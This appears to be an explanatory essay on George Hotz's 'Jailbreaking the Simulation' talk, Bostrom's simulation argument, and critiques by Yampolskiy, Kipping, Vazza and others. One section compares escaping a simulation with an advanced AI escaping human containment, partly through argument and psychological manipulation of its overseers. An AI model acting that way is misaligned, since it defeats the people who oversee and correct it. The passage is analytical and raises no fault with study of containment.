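# George Hotz's "Jailbreaking the Simulation" talk and the objections to escaping a simulation

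## What Hotz said, and the argument it draws on

The simulation hypothesis holds that our world, ourselves included, runs on a computer in some other world. The simulators are whoever built or operates that computer, and base reality is a world that nobody simulates. Most of the present discussion goes back to 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published an argument tying the probability of the hypothesis to what advanced civilizations do with their computers. In March 2019 the American hacker George Hotz started from the hypothesis in "Jailbreaking the Simulation", a talk at SXSW, a festival of technology, film and music in Austin, Texas. He told his audience that people should work on getting out.

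Hotz became famous at 17 for altering an early iPhone to work with phone companies other than AT&T (Reason, *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage*). He was later the first to jailbreak Sony's PlayStation 3. He then founded comma.ai, which, according to Fortune (2017), gives people the technology to make their own cars drive themselves.

Jailbreaking a device means removing limits that its maker built into it, usually so that the owner can run software the maker has not approved. Jailbreakers ordinarily use an exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in a system to make it do something its designers did not intend. The talk's title applies this idea to the universe, with the simulators in Apple's place. The comparison is imperfect because Hotz cracked his first iPhone by opening the case and interfering with the wiring, while simulated people would be more like programs running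 on the phone, which cannot open its case.

### The talk

Hotz spoke on Friday 8 March, the first day of the festival, and SXSW put a recording online on 2 April. Nick Statt (2019) covered the talk for The Verge in *Comma.ai founder George Hotz wants to free humanity from the AI simulation* and reported that the festival had advertised it as an inquiry into whether breaking out of a simulated universe would let us "meet God" and kill him. A user called attofishpi posted a longer text that fits this description in a Philosophy Now forum thread, *Jailbreaking the Simulation - George Hotz*. The text opens with "We are in a simulation" and infers that God is real. It then proposes to work out, from "parallels to worlds we have created", what actions are available to us, and ends with the questions "Can we get out? Meet God? Kill him?"

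In this text, "God" means the simulators. The Irish Times took the word that way in *Famous hacker raises eyebrows at SXSW with simulation hypothesis talk*, and a blog post written five years later, *Jailbreaking the simulation* (2024), gives some idea of how theology came into the talk. The blogger agreed with Hotz that people often treat atheism as a religion and use the Big Bang to stop further questions instead of asking what produced it. The blogger also understood Hotz to think that humanity may have become self-aware enough to notice the process that created it, and that the world above ours is probably much like ours. The blogger disagreed about the resemblance, because anything able to create us would exceed what we can picture. This is one listener's impression, but the disagreement matters for any plan of escape, because someone who wants to attack a computer in another world can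 only guess what it is like from the computers in ours.

"There's no evidence this is not true," Hotz told the crowd, according to Statt's report. He added that it is easy to imagine beings far cleverer than us who could build "a cage you wouldn't even recognize". The second remark explains the first, because people inside a good enough cage would find no trace of it and so should not take the absence of traces as proof that they are free. But people in base reality would find no traces either, so Hotz's remarks make the hypothesis hard to rule out without changing its probability. Statt described Hotz's state of mind more cautiously than the festival text did, writing that Hotz was tormented by the possibility that we live in a simulation watched by some extraterrestrial, supernatural being or artificial intelligence beyond our understanding.

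In *Hacking the Simulation*, Roman Yampolskiy (2022), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes Hotz's boldest factual claim: "it's possible to take actions here that affect the upper world". In a weak sense, this is close to trivial. If anybody is watching the simulation, whatever we do changes what they see, and to that extent we affect their world, as a character in a video game affects the player. The talk's title implies something stronger, which is escape. Simulated people escape, in the sense used here, if they deliberately gain information about the simulators' world, influence on it, or existence in it. Yampolskiy, who wanted to find methods of escape himself, noted that Hotz had supplied no "actionable insights".

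Hotz did propose a way to organize the effort. He thought a religion might suit it better than a company, and said the goal of his church would be "realigning society's efforts toward getting out". "With companies, you only really lose," he said, in remarks that Futurism reprinted from The Verge, while churches might be "much more aligned toward these goals". The reasoning is presumably that a company has to sell something within a few years, while a church can hold people to a distant aim for generations without showing results. Whether anyone should want that in this case depends heavily on whether the aim is real, and Hotz soon began to qualify what he had said about that.

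### What he later said he had meant

Later in 2019, Hotz gave an interview to Lex Fridman, an autonomous-vehicle researcher and podcast host, who had only read about the talk and asked what its message was. In *George Hotz* (2019), episode 31 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hotz replied that it "wasn't a very practical talk" about how to escape. He said it was about "restructuring an us versus them narrative". He thought that humanity was in big trouble if it continued on its present path with technology, and that he was too, as a member of the species. He believed people would already be on a better path if they could learn to "think upwards", about the simulation and how to leave it. He assumed that he would be much more intelligent by the time he got out, and could decide then what to do.

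Hotz compared this with the space race. He said that rockets and the colonization of Mars had given an earlier generation a shared story, but that the story no longer matters as much, and he hoped good new ones would replace it. On this account, the simulators give everyone a common direction, as the Moon did in the 1960s, and make rivalry between groups of humans look small by comparison.

Fridman asked about the talk again the following year, and Hotz answered more bluntly in *George Hotz* (2020), episode 132 of the same podcast. He said many people had "misinterpreted the point" of the talk, which "was not literally to hack the simulation". He had hoped to make people notice how small they are and look at how they spend their time. He had no complaint about celebrity gossip, which he said everyone knows is only fun. He was criticizing the economy, particularly the idea that we must all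 push up the stock price. Hotz called himself a big fan of capitalism but said that the game now being played is a different one, with rigged rules. He then suggested that "maybe" the real point of the talk was to "stop playing these fake human games" and play the real one, whose rules nature wrote.

Hotz treated the talk as rhetoric in both explanations, but he described the problem and the remedy differently. In 2019 the problem was conflict and dangerous technology, and the remedy was to look up and out of the world. In 2020 the problem was triviality, and the remedy was to attend to the natural world, which is advice that doesn't depend on the idea of a simulation. He did not withdraw the literal idea, however. Asked in 2019 whether we live in a simulation, he said yes, adding that the claim might be impossible to test. In 2020 he described hacking the simulation as, in effect, the goal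 of theoretical physics, and said that we are nowhere near it yet.

The talk can be read literally or as rhetoric, and each reading needs a different defence. On the literal reading, Hotz claims that we live in a simulation, that people inside it can act on the world outside, and that society should put serious effort into doing so. Evidence about computers, physics and the likely conduct of simulators bears on all three claims, and the whole project fails if we live in base reality. On the rhetorical reading, he claims that people who imagine themselves inside a simulation will quarrel less or waste less of their lives. That could be true or false whether or not we live in a simulation. Someone who decides that she is a few bytes in another being's computer may well conclude that her neighbours are too and that nothing she does to them matters. Hotz offered no evidence about which effect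 to expect. Support for one reading also doesn't carry over to the other. An inspiring story is no reason to found a church that hunts for exploits, and a sound argument for the simulation hypothesis would not show that believing it makes people kinder.

### Bostrom's argument

For the literal reading, the missing piece is a reason to think the hypothesis probable, as opposed to merely hard to refute. Bostrom's paper is where people usually go for one. He intends the hypothesis without any metaphor: as he told Fridman in *Nick Bostrom*, another episode of the podcast, it means that some advanced civilization built a lot of computers and that our experience is a product of them. What Bostrom (2003) argues in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* is that at least one of three propositions is true:

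1. The human species is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, meaning a stage at which it has most of the technology that physical law and available resources permit.
2. Any posthuman civilization is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of ancestor simulations, which are simulations of its own past detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

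The argument starts from an assumption that Bostrom takes from the philosophy of mind and calls substrate-independence. On this view, a mind does not need a brain made of cells, and a computer could be conscious too if it carried out the right processes. Bostrom needs only the claim that a program would have experiences if it reproduced a human brain in fine detail, down to the individual connections between nerve cells. He does not need the stronger claim that any program that behaves intelligently has experiences. Readers who reject even the weaker claim can reject the argument, because on their view an ancestor simulation would contain no conscious beings, and their own consciousness would show that they are not in one.

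Bostrom next estimated that simulating every human mind that has ever lived would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and thought that a computer with the mass of a planet might perform about 10^42 operations each second. Such a machine could simulate the mental history of humankind in about a millionth of a second, so a civilization that wanted to run ancestor simulations could run an enormous number of them. He remarked that this estimate is not philosophically necessary. If no civilization can ever build machines of that kind, then no civilization becomes posthuman in the required sense and the first proposition is true.

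The core of the argument is a count. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations at our level that go on to become posthuman, and let *q* be the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations. Let *N* be the average number of simulations that each of these runs. (Bostrom's own symbols are longer.) Suppose that an average civilization contains *H* people before it becomes posthuman, and that an average simulation of such a history contains *H* people as well. Then for every *H* people who live in base reality there are *p* × *q* × *N* × *H* people who live in simulations. *H* cancels, and the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

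*f* = *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1).

*Simulation Argument*, Alex_Altair's entry on the Alignment Forum, uses the simplest case, in which there is only one civilization, and it survives and simulates its own history a thousand times. Simulated minds then outnumber unsimulated ones by a thousand to one, and *f* is 1000/1001. Cases in which most civilizations run no simulations are more instructive. Suppose that wherever simulations exist, simulated people outnumber real ones by a million to one, so that *N* is a million. The value of *f* then depends on how many civilizations become able to run simulations and choose to do so.

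| Civilizations that run ancestor simulations (*pq*) | Simulated people for each real person, overall (*pqN*) | Fraction of people who are simulated (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 1000/1001, about 0.999 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.5 |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | about 0.001 |

If one civilization in a thousand runs simulations, nearly everybody is simulated, but if only one in a billion does, hardly anybody is. The formula does not determine which of these rows is correct. It implies only that if *N* is huge, *f* can be well below 1 only if *pq* is tiny, which requires that few civilizations survive or that few survivors want to run simulations. Those are the first two propositions, and if both are false, the third is true.

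To get from a fraction of a population to a probability about oneself, Bostrom adds a premise he calls a weak indifference principle. Suppose you know that a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are more or less likely than other people's to be simulated. Then your confidence that you live in a simulation should be *x*. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that occurs in some percentage of the population, has no visible effects, and can be detected only by a laboratory test. If you have not taken the test, that percentage should be your confidence that you carry the DNA. The principle is weak because it covers only uncertainty about which member of a known population you are. It does not tell you to spread belief evenly over the three propositions, or over any other set of theories you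 know little about.

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional. He argues that people who expect our descendants to become posthuman and run many ancestor simulations must accept that we are probably in one now. People who expect extinction, or who think advanced civilizations would have no interest in such simulations or would forbid them, can accept every step of the argument and still believe they live in base reality. Even in *The Simulation Argument* (2003), his version for newspaper readers, Bostrom wrote of "a significant probability" that the reader is simulated, a much weaker claim than "We are in a simulation".

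### Whether Hotz makes the argument

The published accounts of the talk do not attribute such a count to Hotz. Futurism and the Irish Times report his conclusion and his plan. The 2024 blog post discusses atheism, the Big Bang and self-awareness, and the festival text reasons by analogy from worlds that we have made. In both interviews, he takes the hypothesis as his starting point. He asserts Bostrom's third outcome without explaining why the first two are false.

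Some of Hotz's other opinions, however, favour the first two possibilities in Bostrom's argument. In the 2020 interview, Fridman asked him about intelligent life elsewhere. Hotz answered that it had existed but that something must have stopped it from spreading, since self-copying probes travelling below the speed of light could have taken over everything within a million years. He went along with Fridman's suggestion that such civilizations blow themselves up, and suggested that they might instead settle into a permanent stasis, doing nothing but stimulating their pleasure centres. In Bostrom's formula, self-destruction makes *p* small, and a civilization that cares only for its own pleasure may have no use for ancestor simulations, which makes *q* small.

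Hotz could reply that a civilization in stasis might still run simulations, perhaps for pleasure, and that on Bostrom's figures it could run a great many with very little of its computing power. He could also reply that if we are in a simulation, the empty sky is part of the program and is little evidence of how civilizations fare in base reality. Both replies need an argument that he has not given, and without one, his explanation for the silent sky is a reason to doubt the festival text's opening sentence.

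## The case for trying to get out

Read literally, Hotz's proposal depends on four claims:

1. We probably live in a simulation.
2. The simulation has a flaw, or some channel to its makers.
3. People inside can find that flaw or channel and use it.
4. The gain is worth the cost of trying.

Hotz states the first claim outright. In the talk he also stated a version of the second, that our actions here can affect the upper world, but he was less sure of it later that year. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that the simulators might have formally proved that no information can get in or out, and that people inside might then have no way to tell that they were in a simulation. Fridman objected that any complicated system has ways in and out. Hotz replied that this need not stay true. He had been learning Coq, a language for writing mathematical proofs, and said that code which compiles in such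 a language is correct by definition. (It is correct in the sense that it does what its author specified, and the author may have left something out.)

He leaves the other two claims mostly unstated. The festival text covers only whether we can get out. The better path he described to Fridman is a benefit of searching, which people could have without ever escaping. He did not discuss the downsides.

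Nobody gets out unless the first three claims are all true. Let *P* be the chance that they are, *G* the value of getting out, and *C* the loss from trying, which people bear whether or not they succeed. The attempt is worth making if *P* × *G* is greater than *C*. Someone who gives even odds that we are simulated, even odds that such a simulation has an opening, and even odds that we could use the opening should put *P* at one in eight. Yampolskiy argues that people should take escape as seriously as they take the simulation hypothesis, but he concedes that the chance of finding a way out can be no higher than the chance that the hypothesis is true, and is probably a lot lower.

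A defender of the project can accept a very small *P*. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *Bursting out of Confinement*, wrote that even a 1% chance that we live in a simulation would deserve much more thought. If getting out could end all suffering, *G* might be large enough to justify the effort even at odds of one in a million. This is probably the best argument for the project, but small chances of enormous losses count too. If the attempt is about as likely to make the simulators switch us off as to succeed, the expected value could easily be negative, and no one has a good way to estimate either chance.

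### Physics as a search for exploits

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Hotz likened hacking the simulation to theoretical physics. He imagined physicists first finding a grand unified theory, a single set of laws behind the forces of nature, and somebody then searching it for exploits. He admitted that this is still a long way off.

Hackers work this way when they can. Hotz told Fridman in 2019 that he wanted to see every change a running program makes to the state of a computer, so he wrote the same debugging tool four times until it was usable. A physicist inside a simulation has no such tool and can see only what the program does to her world, not the program itself. Yampolskiy cites a discouraging study in which researchers used standard scientific methods on an Atari games system and learned very little about how it works, even though they were outside the machine.

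Even a complete theory of physics would not identify the simulation's flaws. Whether something is an exploit depends on what the designers intended, and from inside, a flaw that always acted the same way would look like another law of nature. Physicists could still use it, but they would have to recognize it by what it let them do. For now, following Hotz's method would require no new kind of research, because physicists already want a unified theory. A society that took his advice today would fund physics and wait, and his church could do little beyond that.

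### Yampolskiy's defence of escape

The fullest defence of literally trying to escape is the paper in which Yampolskiy complained that Hotz had offered no "actionable insights". He put a draft online in October 2022, and Seeds of Science, a journal for speculative work, later published it as *How to Escape From the Simulation*. The journal has volunteers vote and comment on submissions and prints the top comments after the text, so publication there indicates interest more than specialist approval. The paper assumes the simulation hypothesis and concentrates on the other three claims.

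Yampolskiy lists many motives for escaping. In the simulators' world, the answers to our questions about origins, consciousness and purpose may be common knowledge, and there would be more computing power for science. Someone who obtained the source code of our universe might be able to edit suffering out of it. People who got out might become immortal, and they would survive if the simulators shut our world down. He also argues that if the simulation is an experiment on conscious beings, it is unethical, and its subjects should have the option to withdraw.

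The point about computing power is the most secure of these, because a computer that runs our world has to do the work of every computer in it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, make the same point about nested simulations, where each level must have less computing power than the one above. The hope of a better life outside is only a guess, and Yampolskiy admits that base reality could be worse, for instance if somebody designed this world for our well-being.

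He uses the word "escape" for a whole series of achievements:

- People suspect that they live in a simulation, and perhaps find testable evidence.
- They find a consistent glitch and exploit it to learn about the outside world, possibly including the simulation's source code.
- They send information out and begin to deal with the simulators.
- They move their minds into bodies or machines outside, and may gain some control over that world and its inhabitants.

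By the loosest standard here, everyone Bostrom has persuaded has already begun to escape. The scale is more useful for working out what each motive requires. Satisfying curiosity requires only information, ending suffering requires changing the program, and surviving a shutdown requires living somewhere else. The last is the hardest to achieve and has the least evidence to support it. Yampolskiy gives two examples of minds entering a new environment: a goldfish that steers a vehicle on land and a Lego robot that runs a copy of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system. Human engineers did all the work in both cases, and neither animal was trying to leave its original environment.

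Yampolskiy also distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In a partial simulation, the world is virtual but the people are not, as with a virtual-reality headset. In a full simulation, the program generates the people as well. Shutting down a partial simulation might return everyone to base reality, but shutting down a full one would leave nobody to return. Bostrom's argument, the best-known reason for thinking that we are simulated, is based on the number of simulated minds. It therefore supports only the full kind, which would be harder to escape.

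He hopes an opening exists because "most known software has bugs", from which he infers that bugs in our simulation should be exploitable. But a bug isn't necessarily exploitable. Players have reprogrammed Super Mario World using only the ordinary controls, but plenty of bugs just crash the program. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) starts from the same observation and concludes that a bug could terminate the universe. Known software was also written by humans, and even humans have made some of their software harder to exploit. Hotz told Fridman in 2019 that jailbreaking an iPhone had gone from taking one exploit to taking a chain of nine, and Apple had then been selling iPhones for only twelve years.

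The usual reply is that attackers have the advantage. The writer Calum Chace, in *Roman Yampolskiy*, points out that the simulators have to foil every attempt, whereas we have to succeed only once. Hotz had made the same point about computer security, saying that a defender who finds nine holes out of ten still loses. But he also said that criminals get caught if they forget to cover their tracks once. Simulated people would be in both positions, because they need to find only one hole but might alert the simulators with a single slip. The simulators could then, as Chace suggests, rewind the universe to before the attempt.

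Yampolskiy's practical plan is close to Hotz's. He recommends studying quantum mechanics for effects that people could exploit, and he writes that every new quantum experiment can be seen as an attempt at hacking the simulation. Entanglement and similar phenomena feel like glitches to him. Wood admires the paper but rejects this part, arguing that a "simulator of the gaps" is no more compelling than a god of the gaps. Physicists can also predict entanglement very accurately, which one wouldn't expect of a malfunction. Yampolskiy concedes that we cannot read or write the simulation's source code and do not know whether any appeal to the simulators has an effect, so his complaint about Hotz applies to much of his own paper.

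### Moravec's Cellticks

Yampolskiy collected descriptions of escape from the literature and found that in almost all of them, someone outside the simulation helps. The most instructive is a story from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. It is set in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a grid is either on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state according to its neighbours.

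A programmer named Newway runs an enormous Life grid from a random start. Patterns that copy themselves appear and compete, and after many generations some of them, the Cellticks, are intelligent. The Cellticks work out that their world is finite and made of cells, and they discover its rule. They also realize that each tick destroys some of the world's original diversity, so their universe will eventually run down. They look for a larger world that might offer them more time, but they can learn almost nothing about one from the rule and the remains of the starting pattern.

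Then one of their experiments shows that a cell very rarely breaks the rule, turning off when it should be on or the reverse. In Newway's world, a warning light for memory errors is flashing because the computer has overheated and its fan filters need cleaning. The Cellticks record many of these violations and find correlations between distant regions of their world. They theorize that such regions lie close together in some larger universe, and they use the correlations to map part of the computer, including the program that runs them. They find commands in the program that put text on a screen, guess that the text is meant for an operator, and decode a little of the language.

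After many false starts, the Cellticks arrange a huge region of cells into a written message that identifies Newway's program and asks for mail. Newway checks that it isn't a prank, then modifies the program so that typing on the keyboard can change cells. The two sides talk and become friends. With Newway's agreement, the Cellticks translate themselves into the computer's machine language, and Newway stops the Life simulation, which nobody needs any more. Later they acquire cameras, microphones and a mobile body, and begin planning with Newway to escape the larger universe too.

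In this story, the Cellticks learn about the computer through faults in its hardware, not through a bug in the Life program. Those faults only give them information. They escape because the operator, Newway, is watching, can read what they write, and likes them. If Newway had cleaned the filters a week earlier, or had gone home instead of watching the screen, they would have died with their universe.

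Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard describe a real mechanism that resembles the first half of the story. Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory, and if the simulators' error correction were inadequate, some of those flips could disturb simulated physics. If the errors were frequent enough and affected some parts of the machine more than others, people inside might learn something about it. But all of those conditions would have to hold, and competent engineers would try to make the error correction adequate. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard are much less hopeful about the second half, escape. The simulators physically possess the machine, so they can pause it, or extract any part of the information and process it differently. That may give them an insurmountable advantage over people trying to leave against the simulators' will.

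The story also gives the best reason for Hotz's plan to work out the theory before looking for exploits. The Cellticks could recognize an error because they already knew their universe's rule exactly. Human physicists do not know theirs, so when they find something odd, the most likely explanation is a fault in their theory or equipment. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard mention the astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, whose unexplained antenna noise turned out to be the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe.

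### The comparison with contained AI

Yampolskiy's most ambitious argument starts from research suggesting that people could not confine a sufficiently advanced AI indefinitely. He infers that simulated people should be able to escape too, at least with such an AI's help. He argues that either we can escape from our simulation or it is possible to contain an AI.

An AI might be able to escape human confinement even if we cannot escape a simulation, because how well a container works depends on who built it and who is inside. Chace calls the comparison "probably not a true parallel", since the AI would be much smarter than the people confining it, while we are presumably much less smart than our simulators. Yampolskiy himself grants that the two cases could differ, which makes his either/or argument much weaker than it first appears. At most, a simulation that nobody could leave would show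 that containment is possible for someone with the simulators' abilities.

The comparison is also weak because an AI can communicate with the people confining it, while we know of no such connection to our simulators. People build an AI to exchange messages with it, and one whose output nobody ever saw would be safe but useless. Wood describes the contest between an AI and the people confining it as mainly one of argument and psychological manipulation, which requires that the two sides can talk. Yampolskiy acknowledges that we have no device for communicating with our simulators, know nothing of their social life and probably don't know their language. They may be watching us, in which case information already flows outward. But the Cellticks' message worked only because Newway typed something back, and without replies we can't learn whether our simulators are paying attention or what would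 persuade them.

The remaining hope is that our own AI will become more intelligent than the simulators. Wood takes this seriously and asks whether the present difference in intelligence has to last forever. Yampolskiy thinks the idea is promising if the simulators planned only for human-level opponents, but he allows that they may have expected us to build advanced AI and designed the simulation accordingly. Either way, the AI would run on their hardware, and they could pause it while they decided what to do.

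## Whether we are probably simulated

An Irish Times column asked whether belief in the simulation hypothesis was the tech world's version of flat-earth theory. It called the hypothesis intriguing as philosophy but objected to people in Silicon Valley who "have already decided it is real" and preach about hacking it. Futurism criticized Hotz's remark that there is no evidence against a simulation, replying that the same logic would justify belief in Santa Claus or in the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that physicists once thought filled space.

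If Hotz meant the remark as a reason to believe, that reply refutes it, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which doesn't rely on missing evidence. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) explains that he starts by assuming the world is roughly as we think it is, including what we have learned about the limits of computers, and works out what this implies about the number of simulated people. Nobody has an argument of that kind for Santa Claus. The aether is a more interesting comparison, since physicists looked for it and gave up the idea. Bostrom thinks evidence can count against the simulation hypothesis too. The hypothesis would become less likely if we discovered that practically every advanced civilization destroys itself, and more likely if our own came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight.

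Bostrom gives the hypothesis that we live in a simulation a "substantial probability", but he does not claim that it is true. He prefers not to name a number, partly because it would look more precise than his reasons are. In the 2003 paper he thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three outcomes (early extinction, no interest in ancestor simulations, and our being simulated), which would put the hypothesis near one third. He has noticed that people who accept his argument often say it is obvious which outcome is true, but disagree about which one it is. He considers many of them, perhaps all, overconfident.

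### Counting the simulated

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard begin with figures that seem to favour Hotz. The known laws of physics would let a kilogram of matter perform about 10^50 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^16. Even if engineers could use only a billionth of what physics permits, a computer with the mass of a brain, 1.4 kilograms, would perform 1.4 × 10^41 operations per second, enough to simulate 1.4 × 10^25 brains in real time.

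But simulated people also need surroundings. In 2003 Bostrom treated these as needing little computation, partly because the human senses take in only about 10^8 bits per second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard reply that this rate measures how much information the computer must deliver, which reveals little about how much computation it takes to find the right information. By that standard, chess would be easy to solve because a game has only three possible results. The information must also remain consistent when physicists experiment on very small things and compare their results.

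Bostrom replies that the simulators would fill in details only when somebody looked, as video games do. They could read the simulated brains to see where attention was about to turn, and if something went wrong they could edit memories or restart from a saved point. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that this is as easy as it sounds. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) summarize her objections in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*. She asks what algorithm could identify the conscious beings and their intentions, then supply the missing details quickly and consistently. She also notes that small-scale events often affect large-scale ones, as in the weather. Climate scientists can approximate what happens below the scale of their models, but only because they can check the results against a real climate. Editing memories would hide some mistakes,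 though nobody has estimated how much computing power the whole procedure would need.

The more surprising part of Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's paper concerns simulations inside simulations. Let *A* be the computing power that an average person in a civilization devotes to simulating minds, measured in brains and averaged over the civilization's whole history. Let *e* be the efficiency of simulation, meaning the number of operations inside the simulation that each operation of the outer computer yields. Let *C* be the cost of simulating one person's surroundings, as a multiple of the cost of simulating that person's brain. Then the number of simulated people for each real person is

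*r* = *Ae* / (1 + *C*).

If *C* is small and *A* is enormous, *r* is enormous too, as in Bostrom's count. Suppose, though, that the simulated people resemble their makers and eventually build their own computers and devote *A* to simulations. Those computers are part of the simulated surroundings, so the outer computer must do their work too, and *C* must be at least *A*. Therefore *r* is at most *Ae* / (1 + *A*), which is less than *e* however large *A* becomes.

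If the outer computer needs ten operations for each one in the simulation, *e* is one tenth. For every billion real people, there can then be at most 100 million people in their simulations, 10 million in the simulations that those people run, and so on. That adds up to about 111 million simulated people, or 10 percent of everybody. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard say only that the share is most likely under half, because a quantum computer needing no more than two physical operations for each logical one would already be quite an achievement. They also derive an upper limit of one half without assuming anything about efficiency, provided that simulated civilizations use no more computing power for simulations than for everything else.

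They admit that the result is counterintuitive, since one would expect nested simulations to add people. Nested simulations do add some, but a computer that uses power to simulate other computers has less left for simulating people.

The weak point is the claim that *C* is at least *A*, which requires simulated civilizations to run simulations at the same rate as real ones. If they run them at only a hundredth of that rate, the ceiling on *r* rises from *e* to a hundred times *e*. In the example, there could then be ten simulated people for each real one, so more than 90 percent of people would be simulated. If simulated civilizations run no simulations, nested computing sets no ceiling on *r*.

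Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard defend the assumption by arguing that civilizations that wanted to learn something useful would simulate societies like their own, which would in time start running simulations too. Bostrom answers that the simulators could prevent a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or end it soon after it began to. Most civilizations would then be simulated and would never run simulations themselves. Somebody studying the early twenty-first century, for example, could stop the program before its inhabitants built machines that take a lot of computing power to simulate. Bostrom's argument is stronger, because the computing power needed for nested simulations, which produces the ceiling, also gives simulators a reason to avoid them. But both sides are guessing at motives, and simulators who were curious about advanced civilizations would have to let some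 of them run.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also think the apparent absence of life beyond Earth may be the most convincing argument for the simulation hypothesis, because simulators might use simplified physics far from Earth, too crude for life to arise there.

### Even odds

Elon Musk has put the chance that we live in base reality at one in a billion. Kipping (2020), an astronomer at Columbia University, objects in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* that people get such figures by assuming that somebody makes simulated worlds and then counting them. He treats that assumption as uncertain. Since extinction and lack of interest would both mean that nobody makes simulations, he combines them into one hypothesis. The other hypothesis is that somebody does. He gives each a prior probability (the probability before looking at any evidence) of one half.

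If nobody makes simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, and there are *N* simulated worlds and one real one, our chance of being in a simulated one is *N* / (*N* + 1). The overall chance is therefore

½ × *N* / (*N* + 1).

The probability that we are simulated is 25 percent with one simulated world, 45 percent with nine, and just under 50 percent with a billion. It never reaches 50 percent, however many simulations there are. Kipping then accounts for the fact that humanity has not yet made such a simulation. This hardly changes the answer, because most simulated worlds in his model are at the bottom of the hierarchy, where there is too little computing power to make another.

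The figure of one half comes directly from the prior. Someone who began with one third for each of Bostrom's three outcomes would end just under one third, and someone who was 90 percent sure that simulations get made would end near 90 percent. Kipping acknowledges that the prior is disputable, and suggests that even odds may be too generous to the more complicated hypothesis. He also assumes that our existence is equally likely on both hypotheses. A philosopher who thinks that any given person's existence is evidence for a more populous universe would disagree. His calculation does correct Musk, because however many simulations there would be, we cannot be more confident that we are in one than that anybody makes them.

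Kipping assumes that simulated worlds would greatly outnumber the real one, but Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard dispute this. If we apply their ceiling to his calculation, so that simulated people are at most 10 percent of the total even when simulations exist, then a 50 percent chance that simulations exist gives us at most a 5 percent chance of being simulated. Kipping also finds that if we made an ancestor simulation ourselves, our chance of being simulated would rise from just under half to nearly one, because we would have refuted the hypothesis that nobody makes them. With the ceiling, it would still be at most 10 percent.

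### The energy bill

Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, tries to rule out the simulation hypothesis on physical grounds in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Frontiers in Physics, 2025). The surface area of a region of space limits how much information the region can contain, and erasing a bit of information always takes some energy. From these two principles, he calculates what it would take just to load three different simulations into a computer.

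| What the simulators reproduce | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it (erg) |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^108 |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | about 3 × 10^59 |
| The Earth in the detail that experiments require | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^35 |

Full detail means detail down to the Planck length, about 10^-33 centimetres. The first simulation would need about 10^30 times as much energy as the visible universe contains, which Vazza estimates at some 10^78 erg. The second would use up roughly the mass of a globular cluster, a ball of several hundred thousand stars, and about as much again for each time step.

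The third looks feasible, because the Sun radiates that much energy in two minutes. Vazza bases its level of detail on neutrinos, particles that can pass straight through the planet. The most energetic ones physicists have detected correspond to a length of about 10^-21 centimetres, and he infers that the whole interior of the Earth must be simulated at least that finely, in time steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest kind that physics allows, would need more than a million years to produce one second of this simulation. Running it in real time would take at least 10^73 erg every second, about the energy in the entire mass of several million galaxies like ours. The people inside would not notice if the program ran slowly, but slowing it down would not reduce the energy that each step uses.

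Vazza's calculation assumes that the simulators compute the inside of the planet everywhere and all the time. Yet he concedes in a footnote that they could fake astronomers' data about the rest of the cosmos with a modest amount of extra computing. If they can fake what a telescope records, they could presumably also fake what a neutrino detector records, and then they would not need the fine grid. Bostrom says more generally in his FAQ that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation miss his argument. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in a commentary in the same journal. In an accompanying post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one but deny that this affects Bostrom's basic premise. On Mastodon, Vazza (franco_vazza, 2026) joked that the two sides could go on accusing each other of missing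 the point forever, and stood by his result.

Vazza accepts the other reply, that the simulators' physics may differ from ours. He generated a million imaginary universes in which six physical constants varied over 40 orders of magnitude, and found combinations that would make the coarser simulation of the Earth feasible. He thinks we can say nothing about universes with entirely different laws. He compares us to conscious creatures in the video game Pac-Man, who would measure energy in Power Pellets and never guess that gravity exists.

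This reply invites an objection, however, because Bostrom's reason for expecting a great many simulations was an estimate of what computers can do according to our physics. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, accuses him of trusting our evidence about the limits of computation while doubting other evidence we have. Bostrom answers that one of the three outcomes holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are in a simulation, the third outcome is true, whatever the physics outside. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound, and the argument works as before.

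That is a good defence of the three-way claim, but it doesn't support the claim that the third outcome is the likely one. If Vazza were right that nobody in a universe like ours could ever run an adequate simulation, Bostrom's first proposition would be true in such a universe. We might still be living in a simulation run under some other physics, but the count would no longer give us a reason to think so.

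### Universes that simulate themselves

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's hierarchy has a top and a bottom, and each level has less computing power than the one above. Neukart and colleagues similarly think that if a computer is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same laws, it will run out of resources and every simulation further down will halt unless somebody outside intervenes. Wolpert (2024) shows in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that the theory of computation alone does not imply such an order.

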